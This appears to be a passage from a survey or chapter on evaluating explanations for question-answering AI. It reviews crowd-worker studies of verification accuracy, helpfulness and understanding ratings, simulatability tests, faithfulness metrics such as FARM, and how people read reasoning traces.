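Across all conditions, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so nine out of ten mistakes were accepting a wrong answer. Explanations could hardly improve decisions about right answers. All participants also had the text, which contained everything needed to check the answer, so an explanation could save effort but add few facts. The same was true in the QED study, which may be why the benefit there was small.

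### Spoken and displayed answers

Explanations helped workers much more in a study by González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. These workers had no passage to consult. A voice assistant called Norby answered a question that someone had typed into Google, and the worker accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers hired 525 people on Mechanical Turk, 75 for each of seven conditions. Each person judged 40 answers, 20 right and 20 wrong, and the researchers discarded the first four as practice.

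Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting an answer. With these payments, it made sense to accept any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. A larger penalty for accepting wrong answers would have raised that threshold, so payments affect response bias too.

In the simplest condition, Norby gave only the answer. In the next, it also gave the model's confidence ("I am 41 percent confident"), which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the model was right. In the explanation conditions, Norby gave the answer and the confidence along with the Wikipedia sentence containing the answer, the paragraph around that sentence, or a one-sentence summary written by the researchers.

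| What the worker received | Verification accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken: answer only | 57.2% | not stated |
| Spoken: answer and confidence | 68.1% | 40% |
| Spoken: with paragraph | 70.4% | not stated |
| Spoken: with summary | 71.3% | not stated |
| Spoken: with sentence | 75.6% | 34% |
| Displayed: with sentence | 74.7% | 32% |
| Displayed: with paragraph | 77.6% | 30% |

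The confidence score alone raised accuracy by 11 points, and the spoken sentence added another 7.5. In a study that compared the sentence only with the bare answer, the whole gain of about 18 points would have appeared to come from the sentence. González and colleagues therefore treat confidence as the baseline that explanations have to beat. The spoken paragraph and the spoken summary did not beat it by a significant margin.

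Because half the answers were right, we can estimate the missing acceptance rates for right answers from the table. They are about 76% with confidence alone and 85% with the spoken sentence. Workers who heard the sentence accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so d′ rose from roughly 1.0 to 1.5. This is a gain in sensitivity, unlike the gain in the worked example. With the spoken paragraph and summary, workers accepted significantly more right answers than with confidence alone, but not significantly fewer wrong ones.

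The paragraph explanation worked well on a screen but poorly when read aloud, even though the text was the same. A reader can skip to the relevant line, while a listener has to hear 30 to 40 seconds of speech. Even on a screen, workers took a median of 16 seconds with the paragraph and 10 with the sentence, and the three-point difference in accuracy was not significant.

The researchers also looked at what misled people. Between 60% and 65% of errors involved an explanation that sounded appropriate but did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, Norby named Saint Anthony of Padua and read out a sentence about his being a Portuguese friar, which didn't mention adoption. Another 30% to 35% involved an explanation that shared words with the question. When asked for the number of teams in baseball's National League, Norby said 30 and quoted a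 sentence beginning "A total of 30 teams play in the National League (NL)". The rest of the sentence adds the American League and gives 15 teams for each, so the explanation contained the right answer, but many workers still accepted the wrong one.

The selection of questions favoured the explanations somewhat. González and colleagues removed items where a right answer came with irrelevant evidence, such as a sentence calling Oscar Nuñez a comedian when the question was who plays Oscar in *The Office*. A real system would produce some of these, and workers would have good reason to reject them. The study also had no displayed condition without an explanation, so the displayed results can be compared with each other and with the spoken ones, but they can't be used to measure how much explanations help on a screen.

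### Explanations that pass judgement on the answer

All the explanations so far support the system's answer, including when it is wrong. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested explanations that assess the answer instead, in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*. They collected questions about Covid-19, with answers from the websites of public health bodies, and had crowd workers rate each answer and explain the rating. Then they trained a model on this feedback to write similar explanations. In one case, the system answered a question about whether students could work in aged care with a passage about precautions in care homes, and the model wrote that the answer did not address the question.

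For the test, two workers labeled each of 60 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each type of explanation had its own set of workers. Accuracy means agreement with the original rating.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Agreement between the two workers (Spearman correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.17% | 0.31 |
| Summary of the answer | 74.17% | 0.30 |
| Written by the trained model | 81.67% | 0.71 |
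| Written by a person | 88.33% | 0.80 |

The gains are large, but the measure favors the human explanations because they came from the same feedback that supplied the reference ratings. A worker who reads "This information does not answer the question" has more or less been told which label the researchers will count as correct. High accuracy then shows that workers followed the explanations.

The model's explanations are a fairer test, since the model could be wrong. Workers who read them labelled 98 of 120 answers correctly, compared with 83 without an explanation. But Li and colleagues do not report results separately for good and bad answers, so it isn't clear whether workers caught more bad answers or only accepted more good ones. They also don't report how often workers followed the model when its label was wrong. That matters a lot for this kind of explanation, because people who accept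 the model's labels without checking can't be more accurate than the model.

The summary row is a useful control because a summary contains no verdict and no new information. Accuracy still rose by five points. Li and colleagues suggest that any explanation may make workers think more about the answer, but the difference is only six verdicts, so it could also be due to chance.

### Does the rating predict the benefit?

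Pafla and colleagues measured both felt helpfulness and performance in the same people. After judging each answer, participants rated how helpful the explanation was for judging it, on a five-point item taken from Schuff and colleagues. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to do worse (r = −0.26). Those who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse, and this correlation was stronger (r = −0.38).

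Similarly, participants rated human highlights about 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients, but gave correct verdicts less often with the human highlights (72% against 81%). This difference in accuracy was not significant. The researchers speculate that people who saw the less helpful-looking highlights checked the text more carefully, and those people did take longer.

I don't think this shows that feeling helped makes people worse at the task in general. A correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people, and it depends on how many of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted nearly all the right answers, so they differed mostly in how they handled the wrong ones. The correlation therefore largely means that people who felt helped accepted more wrong answers. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, those people might have done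 at least as well as the sceptics.

The result also depends on comparing participants rather than questions. Participants found explanations more helpful when the answer was right, and they also judged those answers most accurately. Pooling all the individual judgments could therefore link higher ratings to better performance, even though the participants who gave higher ratings did worse.

In the study by González and colleagues, helpfulness ratings reflected only large differences between conditions. Half of the workers who heard just the answer agreed that Norby's responses were helpful for deciding, compared with at least 80% in every other condition. Among those other conditions, only the displayed paragraph stood out, at close to 90%. It also had the highest accuracy, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the spoken sentence than with confidence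 alone, and the ratings did not distinguish the two. A developer relying on the survey would therefore have had no reason to add the sentence.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a case where people preferred the less useful explanation. Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI listed the main ingredients it had recognised for half of the photographs and showed four meals it classed as similar for the other half.

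Workers noticed the AI's errors more often when they saw photographs of similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients. Perhaps lists are easier to read, while people look more carefully when they compare photographs. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a worker could see that the comparison photographs showed a different dish. In a companion experiment, people who had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own preferred the similar meals, so preferences depended on the task as well as the explanation.

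Preference and trust are not quite the same as felt helpfulness, and judging fat content is some way from checking an answer to a question. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports a study closer to that task, in which 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions by following plans that language models had written. The data include 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan and 5,584 comparisons of which plan people preferred. People were about as successful with plans they preferred as with plans they didn't. They tended to prefer plans that were short or resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success. Plans help people find answers rather than check them, but raters might similarly favour short explanations that echo the question. The National League example shows how that could go wrong.

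In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers answer a question, read an explanation generated by a language model, and answer again. Five workers did this for each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. They called an explanation useful if the workers were wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and not useful if they were wrong afterwards. If the workers were right both times, the researchers labelled the explanation unsure, because they could not tell whether it had helped.

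On yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, 18% of the explanations were classed as useful, 35% as not useful and 47% as unsure. The change in accuracy, which would measure helpfulness, can't be calculated from these figures because the "not useful" group doesn't separate people who stayed wrong from people who gave up a right answer because of the explanation. Accuracy could have changed by anything from a rise of 18 points, if everyone in that group was wrong all along, to a fall of 17, if everyone in it was right at first.

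Joshi and colleagues also asked people to rate eight properties of the explanations, such as whether they were grammatical, factually valid and informative. No single property or pair of properties was enough to identify the useful explanations. This is indirect evidence about felt helpfulness, but it suggests that raters can't easily recognise a useful explanation by judging its qualities one at a time.

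One of the useful explanations, for a question about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. Workers still reached the right answer, because Capone could have read the works with either date. Measured helpfulness depends only on whether people reach the right verdict, so an explanation can score well and still leave them with a false belief about something else.

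Asking people to answer first may also change how they use the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an initial decision before seeing the system's recommendation. If this applies to explanations too, the before-and-after design may overstate the benefit for ordinary users, who see the answer and the explanation together. A separate control group avoids this problem but requires more participants.

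### When ratings are still worth collecting

Helpfulness ratings are easy to collect because they need no control group or gold answers, and every screen produces one. Comparing accuracy takes much more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 1,250 independent verdicts in each condition, and more to examine right and wrong answers separately. Pafla and colleagues had about 120 per condition, which was too few to tell the explanations apart by accuracy but enough to show that people found human highlights more helpful than machine ones.

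As Schuff and colleagues argued, ratings can also indicate whether people would use an explanation at all. Buçinca and colleagues accept, despite their own results, that preference and trust may predict whether people attend to an explanation outside a study, where nobody pays them to read it.

People are also often good at saying what is wrong with an explanation. Nearly 65% of the workers who heard González and colleagues' spoken paragraph said it was too long. Over 85% of those who read the same paragraph on a screen, where it worked best, said its length was about right. Among workers who made a usable suggestion about the displayed paragraph, 40% asked for highlighting, which a developer could not have learned from acceptance rates.

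The rating is reasonable evidence for these purposes, but it is poor evidence that one explanation leads to better decisions than another, especially when people like all the explanations fairly well. A developer with a small budget could use ratings to discard explanations that people dislike or can't follow, then spend most of the money testing the best one or two against a group that sees no explanation.

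The main comparison can still include the rating, as long as workers judge the answer first. The researcher can then check how workers rated the explanations for wrong answers they accepted. If those explanations were rated 6 or 7, workers felt helped while being misled, and the average rating over all answers would not show this.

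## Does the explanation help people understand the model?

A worker who gives an explanation the top understanding rating, a 7, reports a feeling of understanding. It does not follow that she could now predict the model's other answers, or that the explanation is a true account of how the model arrived at this one.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example in which the feeling of understanding a model is misleading. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. This explanation makes sense, and a reader would expect the same answer about any other pork dish. But when the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no.

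People can also predict a model's answers without understanding how it works. Anyone who knows the capital of France can predict that GPT-4 will answer "Paris" when asked for it. And an accurate description of a model can be useless to a reader. Chen and colleagues point out that a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, describe its workings perfectly but are hard for people to interpret.

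| What "understanding" could mean | How a researcher can check it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The reader feels that she understands | Ask her | understanding rating |
| The reader can predict what the model will do | Have her predict its outputs and compare | simulatability |
| The explanation truly describes how the answer arose | Change what the model reads and see whether its answer changes as the explanation implies | faithfulness |

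### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They warn against conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will believe the program used reasoning that it did not, with legal consequences for the defendant.

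In a thought experiment by Schuff and colleagues, the explanation stays the same while the system changes. It shows why a rating can't separate plausibility from faithfulness. Suppose that, for the question about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, system A finds the name of the desert in one sentence and its area in another, while system B ignores the question and returns the largest area in the text. Both answer 900,000 km² and display the same two sentences as the explanation. The explanation is equally plausible in both cases but faithful only for system A, because system B never used the sentence about Ghanzi.

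The swap is undetectable only while the two systems give the same answers. If another question asks for the area of a lake, and the text also gives the area of the surrounding country, system B will return the country's area. A worker who expected the lake's area then learns that she misunderstood the system. She could not learn this from a single rating screen. In their rating study, Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful and examine only qualities that people can judge without access to the model.

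### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgement of explanations to evaluate faithfulness at all. They make the argument in a sentence or two, but it has several steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.
2. To judge whether it does, a person must already understand that process.
3. A person who already understands the process doesn't need an explanation.
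4. So the people who need explanations can't judge whether they are faithful, and their judgements measure plausibility instead.

For the same reason, they say, people can't supply reference labels for faithfulness in the way they supply gold answers.

Step 2 is too strong when applied to rejecting an explanation. People can see that GPT-4's answer about pork belly conflicts with its explanation about BLTs without knowing how GPT-4 works. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this. They note that, under one common assumption in the field, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. They also cite a proposal to have crowd workers work out which decision an explanation implies, which doesn't depend on the workers' opinion of the explanation.

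Such a conflict is good evidence against an explanation, but it isn't proof. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer by claiming that omnivores can use chopsticks, and then denies that pigs can. These statements are consistent if the model falsely believes that pigs aren't omnivores. Agreement proves even less, because systems A and B would give the same answer for every text in which the right area is also the largest.

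Step 3 fails for people who know the process some other way. A researcher who deliberately built system B knows its rule and can tell that the two Kalahari sentences misrepresent it. She could use such a system to test whether a method of explanation reveals the rule to others. But crowd workers who see only a question, an answer and an explanation don't know the process, so the conclusion holds for them.

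Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that an explanation can pass a fair test of helpfulness and still be entirely unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so their verification accuracy would rise, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

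They would rather have a way to say when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use than have researchers demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be wrong for some inputs.

### How a prediction test works

A simulatability test replaces the worker's opinion with a prediction that can be right or wrong. In its basic form, it has four steps:

1. In a learning phase, people study some inputs together with the model's outputs. One group also sees explanations.
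2. Everyone receives new inputs, without outputs or explanations.
3. They predict what the model will output, even if they think that output would be wrong.
4. The researcher compares the share of correct predictions in the two groups.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output, which shows whether they have learned something general about the model. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then predicts what the model would output if the input were changed. This second test depends more on the particular explanation.

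The comparison in step 4 is essential because people can often predict a model's answer by working out the right answer themselves. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who knows every answer can predict it with 90% accuracy without reading the explanation. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test items so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the rest. Someone who always predicts the right answer then scores 50% on yes-or-no items.

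The explanation can also reveal the model's answer. If people had to predict the model's answer about the Kalahari after reading its explanation, they could copy "900,000 km²" from the second sentence without understanding the model. Researchers usually address this by testing people on items other than the ones explained, although an explanation can still leak information in less obvious ways.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found such a leak in tests that use language models as simulators in place of people. In one task, the model under study assigned short biographies to occupations. An earlier version of the test had replaced the occupations with codes such as "Class_0", so that the simulators couldn't solve the task directly and had to rely on the explanations. Poché and colleagues added a decoy explanation that only revealed which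 occupation each code stood for. The decoy beat all the real explanation methods of its type, although it contained nothing about how the model decides.

Without the codes, simulators that knew only the class names matched the model on over 70% of items in several datasets. The model got half of the items wrong, so the simulators must have shared at least 40% of its errors. These figures are not direct evidence about people, but a human study that hides the labels could have the same flaw. The researchers recommend including a decoy that gives away the labels, which would reveal the flaw.

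### Do the explanations people rate highly help them predict?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

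- LIME listed a few words or personal details, with a weight for how much each pushed the prediction up or down.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely.
- The prototype method showed the most similar example the model had learned.
- The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped.
- The composite combined all of these.

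In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The model's prediction stayed the same for half of the altered inputs.

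While reading the explanations, students also answered "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a seven-point scale. This question is very similar to the understanding item. The table combines both tests and shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after students saw explanations. Accuracy before the explanations was about 63% for reviews and 71% for income.

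| Explanation | Reviews: change in accuracy | Reviews: mean rating | Income: change in accuracy | Income: mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

LIME's gain on income is the only significant change in the table. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, the prototype method also had a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Two significant results out of 20 comparisons is not much, since chance alone would produce about one. Also, no group did both rounds without explanations. Students in the second round had seen all the material before, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

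The composite had the second-highest rating for income but the smallest gain. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly. For reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. At the upper end of that range, the difference between a 1 and a 7 would be around 30 points, so the study is too small to rule out a useful relationship. But it gives no reason to trust the ratings as a measure of predictive ability.

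One of the failures shows that an explanation can seem clear without helping people predict the model's output. The model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it implies nothing about the new one. The model's prediction had changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods were correct.

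Seeing how the model behaves on similar questions may help people more. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, had Mechanical Turk workers identify a secret picture by questioning a program that often answered wrongly. Some workers also saw the program's answers to five related questions. They won 71% of their games with this help and about 65% without it. Other workers instead saw which parts of the picture the program gave most weight to, and they won 67% with that help and 65% without. Winning takes more than predicting the program, but players had to work out when to believe its answers.

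### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hase and Bansal's models sorted inputs into two classes, and their explanations were mostly scores, rules and examples. Chen and colleagues adapted counterfactual simulation to language models that explain themselves in ordinary sentences. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts to answer. The test works like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
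2. Language models write ten new questions that relate to the explanation.
3. Three Mechanical Turk workers judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. They follow the explanation where it applies and use their own knowledge to fill gaps.
4. The researchers drop the questions for which the explanation implies no answer, put the rest to the model and compare its answers with the workers' inferences.

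From this they calculate two measures:

precision = matching answers / usable questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of usable questions

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The new questions ask whether penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for penguins and ostriches but nothing for bats, so the question about bats is not counted. If the model answers "no" to the other two, precision is 0. The model's answers are all true, but its explanation would have led people to expect "yes" for both birds.

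One of the similarity scores Chen and colleagues use to measure generality is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring very common words. The questions about penguins and ostriches share "fly", out of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3 and the generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An explanation that applied only to near-identical questions would have a generality close to 0.

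Chen and colleagues found that precision for GPT-3.5 was about 77%, whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. For GPT-4, it was 81.1% with the reasoning first and 83.9% with the explanation afterwards. These results don't support the idea that reasoning written before the answer is a better guide to the model. Because the percentages were published in 2023, they probably don't apply to current models.

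The researchers also made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, using only questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the measure can detect a bad explanation. But nobody made predictions without explanations, so this result doesn't show that the ordinary ones helped. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did as well on the new questions, a worker who knew the facts and ignored the explanations could have predicted the models' answers almost as accurately by assuming they were correct.

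Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question, and compared these ratings with the explanations' precision. The correlation was almost zero (0.01 to 0.02), while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

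The correlation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, though the conclusion may be right. With ten new questions per explanation and roughly 59% of them usable, each precision score rests on about six questions. If an explanation's true precision were 80%, its measured score would typically be off by around 16 points by chance, while the averages for the four kinds of explanation differ by only about 7 points. With this much noise, the correlation would be low even if the relationship were real.

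In Hong and Roth's (2026) *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw a StrategyQA question and the answer of a "robot", which was GPT-4, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
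| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions, all follow-up questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Correct predictions, follow-ups that add background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Correct predictions, follow-ups that change a premise | 36% | 40% |

Confidence rose a lot, while accuracy rose by two percentage points, or 14 predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call this a modest improvement, but it could easily be chance. To reliably detect a gain that small between two separate groups, a study would need about 9,200 independent predictions in each. When the follow-up changed a premise, people's accuracy was below 50% both times.

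The volunteers' written reasons help explain the pattern. People did well when the explanation included a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. In other cases, they focused on a detail that didn't matter. One volunteer reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the robot would also judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

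Language models also made the predictions, and explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 30. Unlike the volunteers, these models could decline to guess, which probably lowered their starting scores. Even so, a developer who tested explanations only on language models would probably overestimate how much they help people.

### Checking the model directly

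Prediction tests show what people can do with an explanation. To learn whether the model relied on the sentences in its explanation, researchers can remove them and see whether its answer changes. Schuff and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into the fact-removal score (FARM), which requires no raters or gold answers.

The model first answers each question from the full text. The researchers then remove up to k of the sentences in its explanation, starting with the ones it scored as most relevant, and let it answer again. The share of answers that change is c_rel. They do the same with sentences outside the explanation, which gives c_irr. If the explanation contains what the model used and nothing else, c_rel should be high and c_irr low. The score is

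FARM(k) = c_rel / (1 + c_irr)

For Qi's model with k = 4, the largest number of sentences in any gold explanation, 77.06% of answers changed when explanation sentences were missing and 16.39% when other sentences were missing:

FARM(4) = 0.7706 / (1 + 0.1639) ≈ 0.662, or 66.2%

The answer-location score, LocA, checks whether the answer appears in the explanation. If I is the number of answers inside the explanation, O the number found only elsewhere in the text and A the total, then

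LocA = I / (A + O)

For Qi's model, 67.48% of answers were inside and 11.55% outside, so LocA is 0.6748 / 1.1155, or 60.49%. The rest were in neither place, for example because they came from an article's title. Workers have most reason to suspect a silent fact when the answer is outside.

| Model | c_rel(4) | c_irr(4) | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi's model | 77.06% | 16.39% | 66.20% | 60.49% |
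| Regularised model | 81.69% | 11.41% | 73.32% | 67.92% |
| Select & Forget | 86.05% | 13.91% | 75.54% | 70.60% |

The row for Select & Forget shows that nearly 14% of its answers changed when its designers removed sentences it had not selected, even though they built it to answer only from the sentences it selects. This is probably because the model processes the whole text before it discards anything, so its representations of the selected sentences can contain information from the others. Removing a sentence could also change which others it selects. The result illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that researchers should test claims that a model is interpretable by design.

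Both scores have weaknesses. The denominator of FARM only ranges from 1 to 2, so irrelevant changes can at most halve the score. A model that changed every answer whichever sentences were missing would score 50%, the same as one that changed half of its answers when explanation sentences were missing and none otherwise, so it is better to report c_rel and c_irr as well. LocA tends to be higher for longer explanations, since an explanation that reproduces the entire text contains every answer that appears there. It also can't show whether the model used the other sentences in the explanation. For horilka, it would count "distilled from grain" as inside the explanation whether or not the model used the sentence about cereal.

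If a model copies its answers from the text, removing the sentence that contains an answer forces the model to change that answer. This shows that the model needed the sentence, but not how it chose the words of its answer over others.

### How people read reasoning traces

A reasoning trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, so readers may be especially inclined to rate it highly for understanding. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 for 15 simple arithmetic problems.

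To find which earlier sentences influenced a target sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. If the target's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. A language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers confirmed its judgments by hand on a sample of 200 sentences. They then showed 80 Prolific participants the trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked, and asked them to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the new version of the target began.

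Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, a difference of about two correct answers over 50 questions. The best participant got 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. People therefore often shared the same wrong idea of what had influenced the model. They did better with DeepSeek-R1's traces (38%) than with Qwen-3's (21%, worse than guessing).

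In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model next writes about what it should find first. Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem.

This example also shows the limits of the test. The model can do without the sentence that repeats the numbers because they are still in the problem. Deleting "Hmm" changes what the model writes next, but it may well reach the same total. A reader who thinks the model multiplied 60 by the number of sprints could be right about how it got the answer and still fail the test. The study is good evidence that people can't see how one sentence of a trace leads to another, but much weaker evidence about whether they can see what determined the final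 answer, because the researchers didn't measure that.

### What to ask crowd workers

The understanding item is a fair question about the worker's own experience, so researchers should report the result as felt understanding. Workers can also judge whether the answer follows from what is on the screen, which requires no knowledge of the model. One participant in the rating study by Schuff and colleagues complained that the system "doesn't really state how it came up with this answer" because the explanation was only about other fights. Researchers could collect more of these useful observations by asking workers to mark the sentence that the answer came from, with an option for "none of these", though the marked sentence would still be only the apparent source.

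To find out whether workers understand the model in a stronger sense, the researcher needs answers she can check. After the rating, she could show workers a related question and ask them to predict the system's answer. A second group would do the same without having seen the explanation. It's better to require a prediction from everyone and ask separately how sure they are, because if workers could skip questions, explanations that apply to only a few cases would look better than they are.

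HotpotQA answers are short phrases, so workers could rarely guess the exact wording of the model's answer. Chen and colleagues suggest letting people choose the model's real output from a list that also includes invented ones. The list should include the correct answer when the model got the question wrong, since otherwise workers could pick the option they know to be true.

Researchers could also ask workers whether the system would have given the same answer without a particular sentence. They can check this by removing the sentence and running the system again, as in FARM. For a reasoning trace, it seems better to ask about the final answer than about the next sentence, because users care about the final answer.

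All of these checks require running the system on new or altered inputs. A researcher who has only stored outputs, for example from an old leaderboard entry, can't do this. She can measure how well people feel they understand the system, but not whether they are right.

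## Do raters keep the three questions apart?

Collecting three ratings is more useful than collecting one only if workers respond to the three statements separately. If they rate by overall impression instead, a worker who likes what she sees could click "correct" and give both explanation items a 7, and one who dislikes it could click "incorrect" and give both items low ratings.

The fifteen-system study by Schuff and colleagues can be used to test whether raters keep the three questions apart, because the researchers built some of the systems so that the answers and explanations didn't belong together. Five workers rated each system. Each worker judged 25 questions from a pool of 100, which gives 125 judgements of each statement per system.

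### Combining gold and random parts

Four of the constructed systems pair gold or random answers with gold or random sentences. A random answer is a stretch of text from the question's ten paragraphs that has the same number of words as the gold answer. For the question about the desert around Ghanzi, that could be "town in". These answers are almost always wrong (their average F1 is about 2%), and many aren't the right kind of thing. The random sentences come from other articles, and there are as many of them as in the gold explanation.

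| Answers | Sentences in the explanation | Correctness rating | Helpfulness rating | Understanding rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold | 2.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Gold | Random | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Random | Gold | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Random | Random | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Helpfulness and understanding ratings differed by 3.3 points for the system that gave random answers with gold sentences. They differed by at most 0.6 points for each of the other fourteen systems.

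Both ratings make sense because the explanation shows the worker that the answer is wrong but not where that answer came from, as in the earlier example where the system answered "milk" to the question about horilka.

With gold answers, replacing random sentences with gold ones raised the helpfulness and understanding ratings by 3.8 points each. With random answers, the same change raised helpfulness by 2.5 points and lowered understanding by 0.3. It seems workers found relevant sentences helpful whether the answer was right or wrong, but felt they understood the system only when the sentences led to its answer.

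Five workers per system is very few, and the researchers don't test these differences for significance. As a rough check, suppose workers' personal averages for the same system have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between the averages of two groups of five would then have a standard error of about 0.95 points. The fall in understanding from 6.1 to 2.1 is more than four times that, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in helpfulness from 6.2 to 5.4 is smaller than one standard error and could easily be chance.

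One worker made the opposite distinction, apparently understanding the system's answer without finding the explanation useful: "I see why the model thought it, but it doesn't provide any useful info". None of the fifteen systems shows this pattern in its average ratings, but the comment suggests that at least some workers can separate understanding from usefulness in either direction.

### An error in the correctness ratings

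The published correctness ratings can't all be on the same scale. According to the table's caption, they run from 0 to 2. If 0 means that workers rejected every answer and 2 that they accepted every answer, the rating of 1.0 for random answers, such as "town in", would mean that workers accepted half of them even with the gold sentences in front of them.

The average of 1.0 could also be read another way, because the rating form appears to number its two options 1 for "incorrect" and 2 for "correct". On that scale, 1.0 would mean that workers accepted practically none of the random answers, which is much more believable. But two real systems, AMGN and DecompRC, have a rating of 0.9, which is impossible if the lowest option is 1.

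| Published rating | Answers accepted if the scale is 0 to 2 | Answers accepted if the options are 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (gold answers, gold sentences) | 100% | 100% |
| 1.7 (gold answers, random sentences) | 85% | 70% |
| 1.0 (random answers) | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 (AMGN and DecompRC) | 45% | impossible |

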